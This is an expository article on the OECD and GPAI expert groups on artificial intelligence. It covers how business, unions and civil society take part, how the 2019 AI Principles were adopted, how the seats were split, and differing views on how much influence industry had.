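# OECD and GPAI expert groups on AI, and the role of industry in them

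## The expert groups and how outsiders take part in OECD work on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation whose 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Since 2018 it has run expert groups on artificial intelligence in which employees of technology companies work alongside government officials, academics, trade unionists and civil society organisations. The first group drafted the proposal behind the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding text that 42 countries adopted in May 2019. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of governments launched in 2020, had its own, larger expert group until it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. The experts advise governments, which make the decisions. Because this advice informs texts that many countries use, observers have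 asked how much of it comes from industry.

### The OECD and its Recommendations

The OECD's highest body is the Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission take formal decisions. Under it, committees of national officials each handle a policy field, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, prepares their papers and meetings. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI. The OECD's terms of reference for its AI experts trace this committee to a Council resolution of 1982. It took its present name in 2024 and appears in older documents as the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP).

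A Council Recommendation sets out what governments should do but is not legally binding. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up to it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for those who build, deploy or operate AI systems and five recommendations for national policy. The Council also told the committee to write practical guidance and to report after five years on how countries were implementing the Recommendation. That report led to a revision in May 2024.

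OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but they can have influence beyond the organisation's members. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI Recommendation, the leaders of the G20, which includes large non-OECD economies such as China and India, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. CSISAC, the council that represents civil society in OECD digital policy, attributes this kind of influence to the OECD's consensus process, because a text that has come through it meets less resistance afterwards and can become a de facto standard. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) rated the direct policy impact of the committee's work between 2009 and 2020 as moderate on quantitative measures, though the qualitative evidence was more favourable. It singled out the AI Recommendation as a notable success because of its influence on the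 G20.

### The four stakeholder channels

Companies, unions and campaign groups cannot join the OECD, but they take part in its work through bodies it recognises as representing each group as a whole. The digital policy committee works with four of these bodies. Business at OECD, still widely called BIAC (from its original name, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee), and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) follow OECD work in all areas. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) developed around the digital committee, more than forty years after the other two were founded.

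TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, dates from 1948, before the OECD itself. According to an older TUAC page, it began as the unions' advisory body to the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. Its affiliates, now 59 national trade union centres from 32 OECD countries, pay for it. When the OECD had 30 members, five policy staff and three administrators covered all OECD business for the unions.

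Civil society groups asked for an equivalent at an OECD ministerial meeting in Ottawa in 1998 and got one ten years later. At the next such meeting on the internet economy, in Seoul in June 2008, OECD Secretary-General Angel Gurría recommended formal participation for both civil society and the technical community, according to ITAC's history of its origins. The digital committee accepted both proposals that December, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that sat on CSISAC's steering committee.

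Under the charter in CSISAC's *Reference Documents* (2016), members must endorse the declaration civil society groups made in Seoul, show a commitment to the public interest and represent no business or government. They elect a steering committee of six to eight people, which sees every draft the OECD makes available to committee members. CSISAC's funding has come from donors including the Open Society Institute, the Ford Foundation and the Markle Foundation, and it has a separate travel fund. Under the charter, CSISAC was expected to grow into a general civil society council with the same standing as BIAC and TUAC, and *Reference Documents* records an OECD endorsement of the idea in 2016. In 2024, OECD documents still used the old, narrower name.

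ITAC speaks more for engineers than for a conventional interest group. Its members include standards bodies and domain-name registries, but under its *Charter* it does not claim to represent the views of any of them. The OECD Council recognised ITAC on 15 January 2009. The non-profit Internet Society coordinates the work with volunteers from the member organisations, and the charter provides for no budget.

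In March 2009 the OECD's members agreed one set of principles for all four groups' participation in the committee. The groups receive working documents, attend and speak at meetings, and nominate people to the expert groups, but they do not take part in decisions. Formally, a stakeholder group's objection counts only if a member government takes it up. The OECD excludes even governments that are waiting to join from decisions. Under its *Participation Plan* for the committee, candidates such as Brazil and Peru may only join the discussions and read the papers. CSISAC describes the process more loosely, as member countries and stakeholders reaching a consensus together, which may well be how meetings feel to the people in them.

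BIAC, TUAC and CSISAC told the OECD's evaluators that they were satisfied with their part in the committee's work. The evaluators still advised the committee to periodically review which civil society organisations took part and to keep the interests they represented balanced.

### Business at OECD

The Council set up Business at OECD by a 1962 decision, solely to act as a go-between for the organisation and business. Its core members are more than 45 national business and employers' federations, such as the Confederation of British Industry, Japan's Keidanren and the US Council for International Business. Business at OECD says they represent over 10 million companies. The federations form its general assembly, settle its positions by consensus and may appoint members to its executive board.

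Individual companies take part through the federations. A federation can nominate a company's staff to the policy groups in which Business at OECD works out its positions. Multinationals backed by a federation can also become "Friends", who contribute money and lend staff. International trade associations take part as associate experts. Business at OECD's list of them ranges from fertiliser makers to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, and the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. Federations from outside the OECD, including those of Brazil and India, are observers.

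Business at OECD has wide access to the OECD. Once a year, senior business leaders meet the OECD's ambassadors and Secretary-General to set out their priorities, and a delegation attends the annual meeting of ministers. A brochure for prospective supporters advertises "privileged and unique access" to committee discussions while policy is still taking shape. The OECD's own account supports most of this. The OECD reports that Business at OECD takes part in the vast majority of committees, with over 3,000 private-sector representatives nominated to more than 30 policy groups.

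Business at OECD handles AI through its Digital Policy Committee, which shares its name with an OECD committee. The OECD committee meets twice a year. The business committee meets online twice a month, according to Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee*, and arranges regular discussions between company specialists and the OECD. Its members also attend the OECD's working parties and expert groups. Business at OECD's *2026 Policy Group Profiles* (2026) lists two co-chairs, from the Danish IT company Netcompany and the Japanese electronics company NEC, and nine vice-chairs. Seven of the vice-chairs work for companies: Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Walmart, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The other two come from the Australian and Czech federations. The committee's priorities for 2026 include putting the OECD AI Principles into practice across industries.

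Under CSISAC's charter, by comparison, the liaison officer and one other steering committee member are expected to attend the OECD committee regularly. The two bodies have much the same rights in committee meetings but very different numbers of people to exercise them.

### The sequence of bodies

Five bodies or events recur in any account of this work:

- September 2018 to February 2019: AIGO, the AI Group of Experts at the OECD, meets and drafts the proposal behind the Principles.
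- February 2020: the OECD launches ONE AI, an informal network of experts to advise it on AI policy.
- June 2020: fifteen founding members launch GPAI, with a Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG) of about 150 people.
- 2022: the digital policy committee creates the Working Party on AI Governance, an official body of government delegates.
- July 2024: GPAI and the OECD join their AI work under the GPAI name, and the MEG and ONE AI become a single Expert Community.

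The OECD uses the abbreviation AIGO for both the 2018 expert group and the Working Party of 2022, which are different kinds of body. Company employees were full members of the expert group. The Working Party is a governmental body, although the four stakeholder groups take part. The OECD describes it as consisting mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation credits "AIGO" with the 2024 report on the Principles, and there the abbreviation refers to the Working Party. Anyone who takes it for the expert group will wrongly conclude that company staff had a formal role as authors.

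The Working Party grew out of an informal ONE AI expert group on national AI policies, which the digital policy committee turned into an official body in early 2022.

### How the 2019 Principles were adopted

In May 2018, governments on the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to scope out principles for trust in AI, with a Recommendation to follow in 2019. National delegations and the four stakeholder groups nominated most of the members, and the OECD invited others directly.

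The group, AIGO, had more than 50 experts and met four times. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the first meeting took place in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, and the OECD asked the group to contribute to both the scope and the content of the principles. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted a later meeting, and the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry hosted the last one at the World Government Summit. Two subgroups worked on definitions, one of AI systems and the other of the stages of a system's life from design to retirement. All members, including those from governments, acted as advisers at this stage.

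The OECD's list of participants, however, gives AIGO's chair as Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the digital policy committee. He therefore led both the experts who made the proposal and the governments that received it. This probably helped the proposal advance, and it also meant that a government official chaired the expert group throughout.

Negotiation then moved to the committee, which drafted the Recommendation from AIGO's final document and consulted other OECD bodies. Governments made the decisions at a special committee meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, though stakeholders could still attend and speak. Pam Dixon, head of the non-profit World Privacy Forum, had been a member of AIGO and attended the committee at the Secretariat's invitation, with help from CSISAC. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) reported that agreement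 came at about 4 p.m. on Friday 15 March. Dixon already called the text final, although the Council had not yet formally adopted it.

The Council adopted the Recommendation on AI at its meeting of ministers on 22 May. According to the OECD (2019), 42 countries signed up: the 36 that were then members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The ministers made this decision on a text that their officials had settled two months earlier.

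Accounts differ on how much of the experts' proposal survived the committee. The OECD's page on its expert network says that AIGO's proposal formed the basis for the Principles. The abstract of the paper that set out AIGO's deliberations (OECD, 2019) says only that the group's work informed the draft. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, gives an account between these two, in which the OECD reviewed the proposals and developed them into the Principles. Only a comparison of the texts can settle which account is the most accurate.

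### The rules for ONE AI's experts

Unlike AIGO, which was a one-off, ONE AI was a standing network, first chaired by Adam Murray, a US State Department official. Its written rules show how the OECD understands expert advice. The version dated 17 July 2024 (OECD, 2024) comes from the month of the merger with GPAI.

Under these rules, the expert groups are advisory and are not official bodies of the OECD. They make no official decisions and issue no guidance in its name. Each member country and each of the four stakeholder groups may nominate two experts to a group as members. Any further nominees from a stakeholder group become observers, who in practice take part in the same way as members unless a meeting room is short of seats. Business and the unions therefore have the same formal quota, but the co-chairs decide whether to accept a nominee, and they and the Secretariat can invite additional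 experts for special knowledge or to correct an imbalance.

The Secretariat has a strong influence over the expert groups. Each group has at least two co-chairs, whom the Secretariat nominates and selects in consultation with member countries and relevant experts. The rules call for a balance of government, private sector and civil society among the co-chairs. Experts serve one-year terms, and the Secretariat and the co-chairs agree on renewals. The Secretariat also drafts the groups' reports.

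Experts receive no pay and, except in unusual cases, no travel money. The minimum commitment is about two and a half hours a month, mostly online. A company's policy staff can do this on salary, whereas a small charity has to find the time and the fare to Paris elsewhere. Experts must use their own judgement, whatever the interests of the organisation that put them forward. They must also report any conflict of interest to the Secretariat and co-chairs, who deal with it case by case.

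The co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means nobody speaks against a document, but they can settle for "rough consensus", which requires agreement from at least half the participants plus one. A report can therefore go forward over the objections of a large minority, so the group's membership matters even though the group has no decision-making power. If even rough consensus fails, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report if it describes the disagreement neutrally. The finished report goes to the Working Party and the digital policy committee, where governments decide what happens next.

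## Three assessments of the balance between industry and civil society

Some observers think governments, companies and civil society worked together in the OECD and GPAI expert groups much as they should have. Others argue that large technology companies used the groups to shape rules that the companies would later have to follow. Still others think governments kept control throughout and experts of every kind had little power.

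Most people who praise the groups ran them or took part in them, while most critics have studied international organisations in general. No one appears to have published a systematic study of AIGO or GPAI's MEG, such as one that tracked proposals from companies and civil society from draft to draft. The available assessments are a commentary, some public statements and position papers, academic work on technology companies, and a broad comparison of institutions.

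### The case that the groups worked

Andrew Wyckoff makes the fullest case for the OECD's approach in a Brookings commentary, *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Writing two months after the merger with GPAI was announced, he called the union of the MEG with ONE AI multistakeholderism "at its best" because since 2008 the OECD has formally given outsiders seats, access to most documents and direct talks with governments. He argues that AI is so technical that governments need this kind of help.

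Wyckoff also notes that, with technical input from ONE AI, the OECD produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems that underpinned frameworks for managing risk. It also began work on defining and tracking AI incidents, and on a collection of tools for problems such as bias in training data. He says these results attracted experts who wanted their work to have a practical effect. He expects the merger to give GPAI's work a direct route into OECD recommendations.

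In the Brookings commentary, Wyckoff warns that money from "deep-pocketed entities", including big technology companies and rich countries, comes with conditions. He also thinks that a network of overlapping bodies, such as the OECD, the G7 and the UN agencies, is less prone to capture than a single institution would be. The opposite is also plausible, since more bodies mean more meetings, which a large company can staff more easily than a charity can. Wyckoff does not compare what business and civil society gained from their access. When he calls the merged body inclusive, he is referring to its 44 countries on six continents.

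Wyckoff was judging an organisation he had helped to run. According to his CV (Brookings, 2023), he was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023, a period that covers AIGO, the 2019 Principles and the launch of ONE AI. He also oversaw the development of the OECD's working party on AI, according to his Brookings profile page, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He therefore knows the process first-hand, and his own reputation is tied to it.

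Civil society groups gave a favourable verdict in 2019. On the day the Council adopted the Recommendation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that civil society groups, working through CSISAC, "played a key role" in developing the Principles, as did EPIC's own Public Voice project. CSISAC's *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) has identical text, so the two statements count as one verdict. Both organisations were assessing their own work. The OECD list of AIGO's members shows that EPIC's head, Marc Rotenberg, and CSISAC's secretary, Suso Baleato, held the two CSISAC places.

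In its praise, EPIC pointed to the general content of the Principles, including the rule of law, human rights, fairness and accountability, but did not identify which passages civil society had secured. Rotenberg had also written in *The New York Times* that much more remained to be done, and that democratic countries should set "red lines" for certain uses of AI. The Recommendation is non-binding, so it cannot enforce such limits.

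On the day the committee agreed the text, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum called the final version "strong" and singled out its protections for human rights, privacy and inclusivity. Her opinion carries some weight because she had been in both the expert group and the committee room. But she had joined AIGO at the OECD's invitation, and in the same statement she thanked the committee's chair, the Secretariat and Wyckoff for their leadership. She left open whether the text would have as much influence as the OECD's earlier privacy guidelines. The civil society network OECD Watch later expressed disappointment with OECD guidance for companies in *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI falls short*, though it still called the guidance useful.

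Another reason for including companies, according to Business at OECD, is that regulators need knowledge that the builders of AI systems have. In a post on the OECD's AI website, Business at OECD's project team argued that regulators should know what is feasible for businesses and what trade-offs they face in complying. The team wrote that policymakers are not always close to the engineers and product managers who have to solve the technical problems.

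The post introduced a project that Business at OECD had launched in 2021 at Meta's suggestion. The team interviewed companies about tools they had developed or were using, and wrote case studies of seven: AXA, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. It then worked backwards from these practices to the Principles to find out how feasible each principle was. AXA's case study concerned fairness, for example, and Meta's concerned tools for explaining what a system does.

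Five years after that project began, Business at OECD's *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described multistakeholder dialogue as the "cornerstone" of any effort to regulate AI. Business at OECD argues that such dialogue makes rules effective and practical, and that the private sector now drives AI development, which government research once led. It has a stake in regulation because its members would bear the cost of new rules, and in the same paper it asks for flexible, risk-based regulation that builds on existing laws.

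The argument about knowledge can still be right. An engineer can tell a regulator whether a proposed test is possible, and the regulator may have no other way to find out. But "feasible" often also means "affordable", and a company has a reason to understate what it can afford. Academics and civil society groups can challenge a company's estimate only if they have comparable expertise and take part in the discussion.

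### The case that companies used the groups

The most direct criticism of the OECD process is *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, by Bradley McNeil, a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada. It is a set of slides, and no full paper appears to have followed. McNeil starts from "digital constitutionalism", a scholarly term for initiatives that try to establish rights and limits on power in the digital world. The OECD Principles use this language in stating that those involved with AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. McNeil finds similar wording in the founding aims of GPAI and in texts from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the G7.

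McNeil argues that large technology companies have co-opted the language of rights. They take part in the bodies that develop a text, which for the OECD Principles were exploratory policy forums, technical expert groups and the drafting committee. They steer the agenda in these bodies and elsewhere through consultation submissions, Business at OECD's reports and posts on the OECD's AI blog. They accept the vocabulary of rights but attach it to a market-centred model that keeps rules flexible and relies heavily on technical tools. One of McNeil's examples is that Google answered demands for transparency with "model cards", short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it performs.

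According to McNeil, the texts of different international organisations become more alike as a result, and the same ideas enter national policy. McNeil calls the companies' part in this "constitutionalist theatre".

This argument accounts for influence that a count of seats would not show. A company can support human rights language and still get its way by concentrating on how governments put it into practice. EPIC and Dixon could therefore be right that the Principles contain the values they wanted, and McNeil could also be right that the outcome suited industry.

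The evidence for the OECD in particular is thinner. McNeil uses discourse analysis, the study of how ideas and wording circulate. This method can show that companies had access to the process and that their language resembles the OECD's, but not that a company's proposal changed a sentence. Civil society groups in the same expert group also wanted the references to rights, and governments have their own reasons to prefer flexible rules, including economic growth. McNeil does not test the companies' influence against either explanation.

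D. X. Li's 2025 study of Google uses a method better suited to showing cause and effect. In process tracing, a researcher works out which steps should have occurred if a theory is correct and then looks for them in the detailed record of a case. Li looks for three mechanisms:

- Regulative: the company uses its expertise to build assumptions about technical feasibility into formal regulations and standards.
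- Normative: its own voluntary practices spread through multilateral platforms and gain authority as norms.
- Cognitive: it influences how people understand the problems that governance is supposed to solve.

Li concludes that large technology companies significantly shape the results through all three mechanisms. The regulative mechanism is close to what Business at OECD recommends, since both involve companies telling regulators what is feasible. Business at OECD regards this as a service, while Li regards it as a source of power. McNeil's list of channels includes a Business at OECD report on implementing the Principles. That report features Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, which all took part in the project that Meta suggested. The two sides disagree about whether the rules would have turned out differently if someone else had supplied the expertise.

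Li's summary of the findings refers to "multilateral platforms" but does not name the OECD. Google was connected to AIGO through Verity Harding, an invited expert from DeepMind, an AI laboratory that shares Google's parent company. Her presence does not show that any of Li's mechanisms operated there. A study of one exceptionally powerful company also reveals little about Business at OECD, whose federations represent many industries and must agree on a common position.

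Other academic work supports parts of the case without examining the OECD's groups. Chapman (2026), in *Tech corporations and global governance of AI*, observes that the largest technology companies have a considerable stake in transnational rules, and that some have an interest in harmonising regulation. That interest would give them a motive to work through a body like the OECD. The Stockholm political scientists Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that technology companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. By that standard, companies could make an expert group more useful without making it more democratic.

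None of these academics appears in AIGO's list of participants, so they have no record there to defend, though they have a professional interest in the theories they apply.

### The case that governments kept control

Wyckoff himself provides some of the evidence for government control. He recalls in the Brookings commentary that the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that only governments would make AI policy and set norms, which frustrated GPAI experts who had expected to take part. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) are further evidence, because they limit experts to giving advice. If the groups worked this way in practice, it matters less whether companies or campaigners had more seats.

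Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, come closest to an outside assessment. They wrote for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law, two organisations that advocate a human rights approach to AI. To inform a United Nations advisory body, they examined seventeen existing or proposed institutions as possible models, including the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, its hub for AI policy research. They praised the OECD's work on definitions and thought its mix of governments and other stakeholders worth further study. They said any UN body that copied it should limit states' influence over the choice of representatives, include more people from the Global Majority (broadly, the countries outside the rich West), and make clear how stakeholders take part in decisions and affect the outcome.

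The civil society authors worried about the influence of states at the OECD and did not single out companies. Their evidence is limited, because the study is a draft that relies mainly on public sources and a few interviews, and it covers the OECD in a few pages. Its description of the OECD's experts as chosen by states is only partly accurate for AIGO, which also had members no government had nominated.

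Canales and colleagues suggest Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as one model for giving outsiders more power, because civil society has a permanent seat on its board. But they also report criticism that Gavi has put commercial considerations first by supporting new, more expensive vaccines over wider access to cheaper ones. Outsiders can therefore have a formal vote while industry still has strong influence.

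Government officials make the final decision, but if they adopt most of an expert draft, the experts who wrote it have influenced that decision without a vote. The officials' formal authority also does not show whether they listened more to companies or to civil society.

### Where the assessments part

The disagreement over seats is partly about what to count. Wyckoff is satisfied that each stakeholder group has a recognised place. A critic of corporate influence would also want to know how many people each side had, and which companies entered by direct invitation as well as through Business at OECD.

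None of these authors disputes that governments held the formal power to decide. Wyckoff thinks outsiders have a real part in the process because they discuss issues directly with governments, whereas Canales and colleagues find it unclear how advice leads to decisions. McNeil thinks the important choices are made earlier, when participants settle the terms in which they will discuss a problem.

The assessments disagree most sharply about the texts. Dixon saw strong human rights protections in the Principles. Canales and colleagues object that human rights are not the Principles' main frame of reference, and that a framing based on ethics could weaken existing human rights law. If governments were firmly in control, one would expect the experts' proposal to have changed substantially in committee. Dixon and McNeil would both expect the texts to contain rights language, so its presence alone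 cannot settle their dispute. A better test is whether civil society obtained anything that companies had opposed.

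## Who held the seats and who could decide

Industry had about twice as many seats as civil society in AIGO, and more than two and a half times as many in GPAI's expert group. Government delegates held most of the seats in AIGO and academics held most of those in GPAI's group, so industry and civil society were minorities in both. Despite this difference in seats, industry and civil society each had one vote on GPAI's steering committee until 2024. Neither has had a vote since GPAI merged with the OECD.

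### The 55 members of AIGO

The OECD's list of AIGO's 55 members included 33 people from the delegations of governments or the European Commission. Business at OECD (BIAC) had four places, CSISAC and TUAC had two each, and ITAC had one. The OECD invited the other 13 members directly.

Three of the invited experts worked for companies: Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jason Stanley of the Canadian start-up Element AI, and Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories, part of Deutsche Telekom. Two others are hard to classify. Jack Clark worked for OpenAI, a non-profit that set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, just after AIGO's last meeting. Michel Morvan had posts at the software company Cosmo Tech and at IRT SystemX, a French research institute that brings together public bodies and companies.

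Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum came from civil society. Harvard and MIT supplied two experts each, and UNESCO and the French public research institute Inria supplied one each. Business had seven members, or nine with Clark and Morvan, and civil society had four.

| Group | Members | Share of all 55 | Share of the 22 outside government delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
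| Governments and European Commission | 33 | 60% | – |
| Business | 7 to 9 | 13–16% | 32–41% |
| Universities and public research | 5 | 9% | 23% |
| Civil society | 4 | 7% | 18% |
| Trade unions | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| UNESCO | 1 | 2% | 5% |

Counting the unions as civil society brings that group to six members, or 27% of those outside government, and leaves business only slightly ahead on the narrow count. Grouping them makes sense for measuring how many people were there to challenge companies, since that is part of a union's job. It makes less sense for subjects such as consumer privacy, which are not a union's main concern.

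Some of the 33 "government" members were not officials. Japan sent two professors, New Zealand a university lecturer and Slovenia a researcher from the Jožef Stefan Institute. None of the 33 is listed as a company employee.

The list also leaves out the employers of two of the four BIAC delegates (the other two worked for IBM and Microsoft). Norberto Andrade appears only as "Privacy and Public Policy Manager", his title at Facebook according to IE University's *Norberto Andrade on Policy, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Facebook*. The OECD's later profile, *Norberto Andrade*, lists him at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

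Ludovic Péran's employer in 2018 is less certain. RAISE Summit's speaker biography, *Ludovic Peran*, places him on Google's Responsible AI team and mentions his time in the OECD expert group. Columbia SIPA's *Ludovic Péran* describes later work on Google DeepMind's open models. Neither biography gives the year he joined Google. If he was already there in 2018, all four BIAC places went to very large American technology companies, and the other industries that Business at OECD represents had no delegate. Google's parent company would also have had two people in AIGO, counting Harding.

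No company employee led AIGO's work. The chair was a South Korean vice-minister, and the two subgroups' four moderators came from a Mexican regulator, the US National Science Foundation, the Jožef Stefan Institute and Inria. Companies could also contribute without a seat. The OECD thanks IBM researcher Michael Witbrock for his work in the subgroups, and an official of the American union federation AFL-CIO for contributing to the main group.

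### Company staff in ONE AI

ONE AI consisted of several expert groups, some as large as AIGO. The OECD (2023) counted 54 experts from at least 21 countries in its group on AI futures, whose co-chairs came from IBM, a German ministry and the University of California, Berkeley.

Large companies could have people in several groups. OECD profiles list two Google employees in the group on AI risk and accountability (*William Carter* and *Andre Nakazawa*), another in the group on data and privacy (*Rafaela Nicolazzi*), and a DeepMind employee in the group on computing and the environment (*Alexandra Belias*). The profiles are undated, so the four may not have served at the same time.

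All four worked in policy or government relations. Nakazawa managed Google's dealings with bodies such as the OECD, where he had once worked. People in these roles may know a great deal about AI policy, but they are not the engineers whose knowledge Business at OECD cites as a reason for including companies.

Under the OECD's rules for ONE AI, an expert's place usually depended on their job. Anyone who changed jobs had to tell the Secretariat and the body that had nominated them, which could propose a replacement. The co-chairs also considered attendance when they renewed experts each year. Both rules suit an organisation with several policy staff better than one with a single specialist.

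### GPAI's 150 experts

According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), 56% of the MEG's 150 experts came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions. Industry had roughly 31 experts, about twice as many as civil society and trade unions combined.

Industry made up about 22% of the experts from outside government, well below its share in AIGO. Civil society made up about 9%, half its share in AIGO. Academics' share rose correspondingly.

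The gap was narrower in at least one of GPAI's early working groups. The OECD's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025), which republishes an early report, gives 30 members for the group on responsible AI. Of these, 63% were academics, 17% (five people) worked in the private sector and 13% (four people) worked for non-profits.

Experts listed under "science" could also have links to industry. GPAI's annual report gives the experts' affiliations but not the sources of their research money, so it doesn't distinguish professors with company grants from those without. Some experts also had more than one post. Inma Martinez, who chaired the MEG, lectured at Imperial College London, directed a master's programme at a Spanish university and advised companies and governments. Others worked in corporate laboratories, such as Francesca Rossi at IBM Research and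 Hiroaki Kitano at Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and could fit under either science or industry. The share of experts with company ties may therefore have been higher than 21%, though it is unclear by how much.

The MEG's industry members also came from a wider range of firms than AIGO's. Besides employees of IBM, Sony, LinkedIn and OpenAI, they included the heads of small AI companies such as Gnani.ai in India and Kantify in Belgium. None of the eight people who co-chaired the MEG's working groups in 2023 came from a large technology company. One, Jeni Tennison, ran Connected by Data, a British campaign for giving communities a say over data.

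Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), experts served three-year terms as individuals and did not represent any organisation or country. They had to declare that they had no conflict of interest and stay out of decisions that affected them personally. The work was unpaid, as in ONE AI, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) estimated that it took six to eight hours a month, about three times ONE AI's minimum.

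### What the experts could vote on

GPAI's experts had more formal power than the OECD's. In 2021, GPAI's Steering Committee, which drew up work plans, had six non-government members and five from governments. Revised rules gave each side six seats in November 2022. The non-government seats went to the chair of the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) and to one person each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. Civil society, with 8% of the experts, therefore had as many votes as industry, with 21%.

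If anyone objected to a proposal, the committee needed a two-thirds majority to pass it. With all twelve seats filled, the experts voting together could block a proposal, but they needed the votes of two governments to pass one. A single industry member could neither block nor pass a proposal.

Governments controlled the bodies above GPAI's expert groups. Every member government sat on the Executive Council, which appointed the experts and approved projects and the budget, and a council of ministers set GPAI's overall direction. GPAI's terms of reference ruled out work on "high-level AI norms or policy". The experts voted on which projects to pursue, such as tools and datasets, but not on anything like the OECD Principles.

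GPAI's rules also allowed outside contributors, including companies, to support individual projects with cash or in kind, which was another possible route to influence. If the support was significant, the centre running the project had to notify the Executive Council and Steering Committee in advance, and any member government could block it.

### Why GPAI faltered

GPAI began as a Canadian plan for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. In his Brookings commentary, Andrew Wyckoff recalls that Canada and France wanted an independent institution that they would lead. They put GPAI's Secretariat at the OECD but gave oversight of the working groups to centres in Montreal and Paris. Other countries and organisations had no clear way to contribute, and member governments came to see GPAI as belonging to its two founders.

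This structure also made GPAI hard to fund. Wyckoff points out that a government can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but can hardly fund another government's research centre. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions. Staff came and went, and the work slowed. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

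GPAI's own reports support what Wyckoff said about funding, although his old directorate was competing with GPAI for experts. The MEG's plan for 2024 contained 25 projects, 12 of them new, and Canada and France provided the basic project funding. The new proposals needed a government to adopt them and find more funding.

GPAI's experts had also expected to help make policy, whereas governments wanted practical tools from them. Wyckoff blames this mismatch for a shortage of useful results. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the outgoing MEG chair, Joanna Shields, asked governments to trust the experts, listen to them and give them more power. The group's main recommendation for 2023 was to strengthen the relationship between experts and governments.

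Her successor, Martinez, described how much that relationship depended on personal contact. In early 2023 the United States asked for a quick analysis of generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the MEG responded in May with an open meeting for experts and governments. Martinez credited her direct relationship with one member government. She wrote that the experts and the centres had "fought hard" for a workshop with officials, which 80 people from 18 countries attended in Montreal that September. Both chairs wanted more attention from governments, and neither blamed companies for the lack of it.

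### The terms of the merger

The merger came about because a contract between Canada, France and the OECD for hosting GPAI's Secretariat was due to end in December 2023. According to the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved on 26 June, talks on a new one failed and the members extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 member governments, met five times to find a longer-term solution.

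At a meeting on 7 March, the working group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the partnership at the same meeting. Ministers received the final text in late June with a deadline of 28 June, and silence counted as approval.

The Plenary is now the main decision-making body and meets at least twice a year. It approves the work programme, the budget and the partnership's publications, and admits new members. All members take part on an "equal footing", so India, which does not belong to the OECD, has the same rights as France. Members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget owe €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 under the old GPAI.

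This equality applies only to governments. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community attend the Plenary as observers, who can speak but not decide. The co-chairs of the expert groups and the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo are also observers.

A Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenaries. Outsiders can sit on it and suggest projects, but unlike the old Steering Committee, it makes no decisions. For the rest of 2024, the concept note set aside seats for 15 countries, the EU, the three centres and the co-chairs of ten expert groups, but no separate ones for business, civil society or unions. These were to be part of the permanent arrangement.

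The merger also changed how experts were selected. GPAI had accepted applications from individuals since 2021, when it admitted its first 15. The centres ran a competition in which applicants submitted a CV and a statement of interest. The Steering Committee chose among the applicants, and the member governments approved the choice. Under the later rules, the committees had to balance these self-nominated experts with government nominees.

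Under the concept note, member governments nominate experts, and the Secretariat may invite others to make the group more varied. Experts can no longer nominate themselves, so independent researchers and small charities need someone else to nominate or invite them. The OECD's rules for ONE AI allowed the four stakeholder groups to nominate experts, but the concept note does not mention this.

The experts lost control over publication as well. In the old GPAI, governments could comment on a project's report first, but the experts leading the project approved it and took sole responsibility for it. Since the merger, the Secretariat has drafted reports in consultation with experts, and the Plenary must approve them before they can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts can still run their own projects under a separate brand, but they must give governments three weeks to comment, and they receive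 no money from the partnership's budget.

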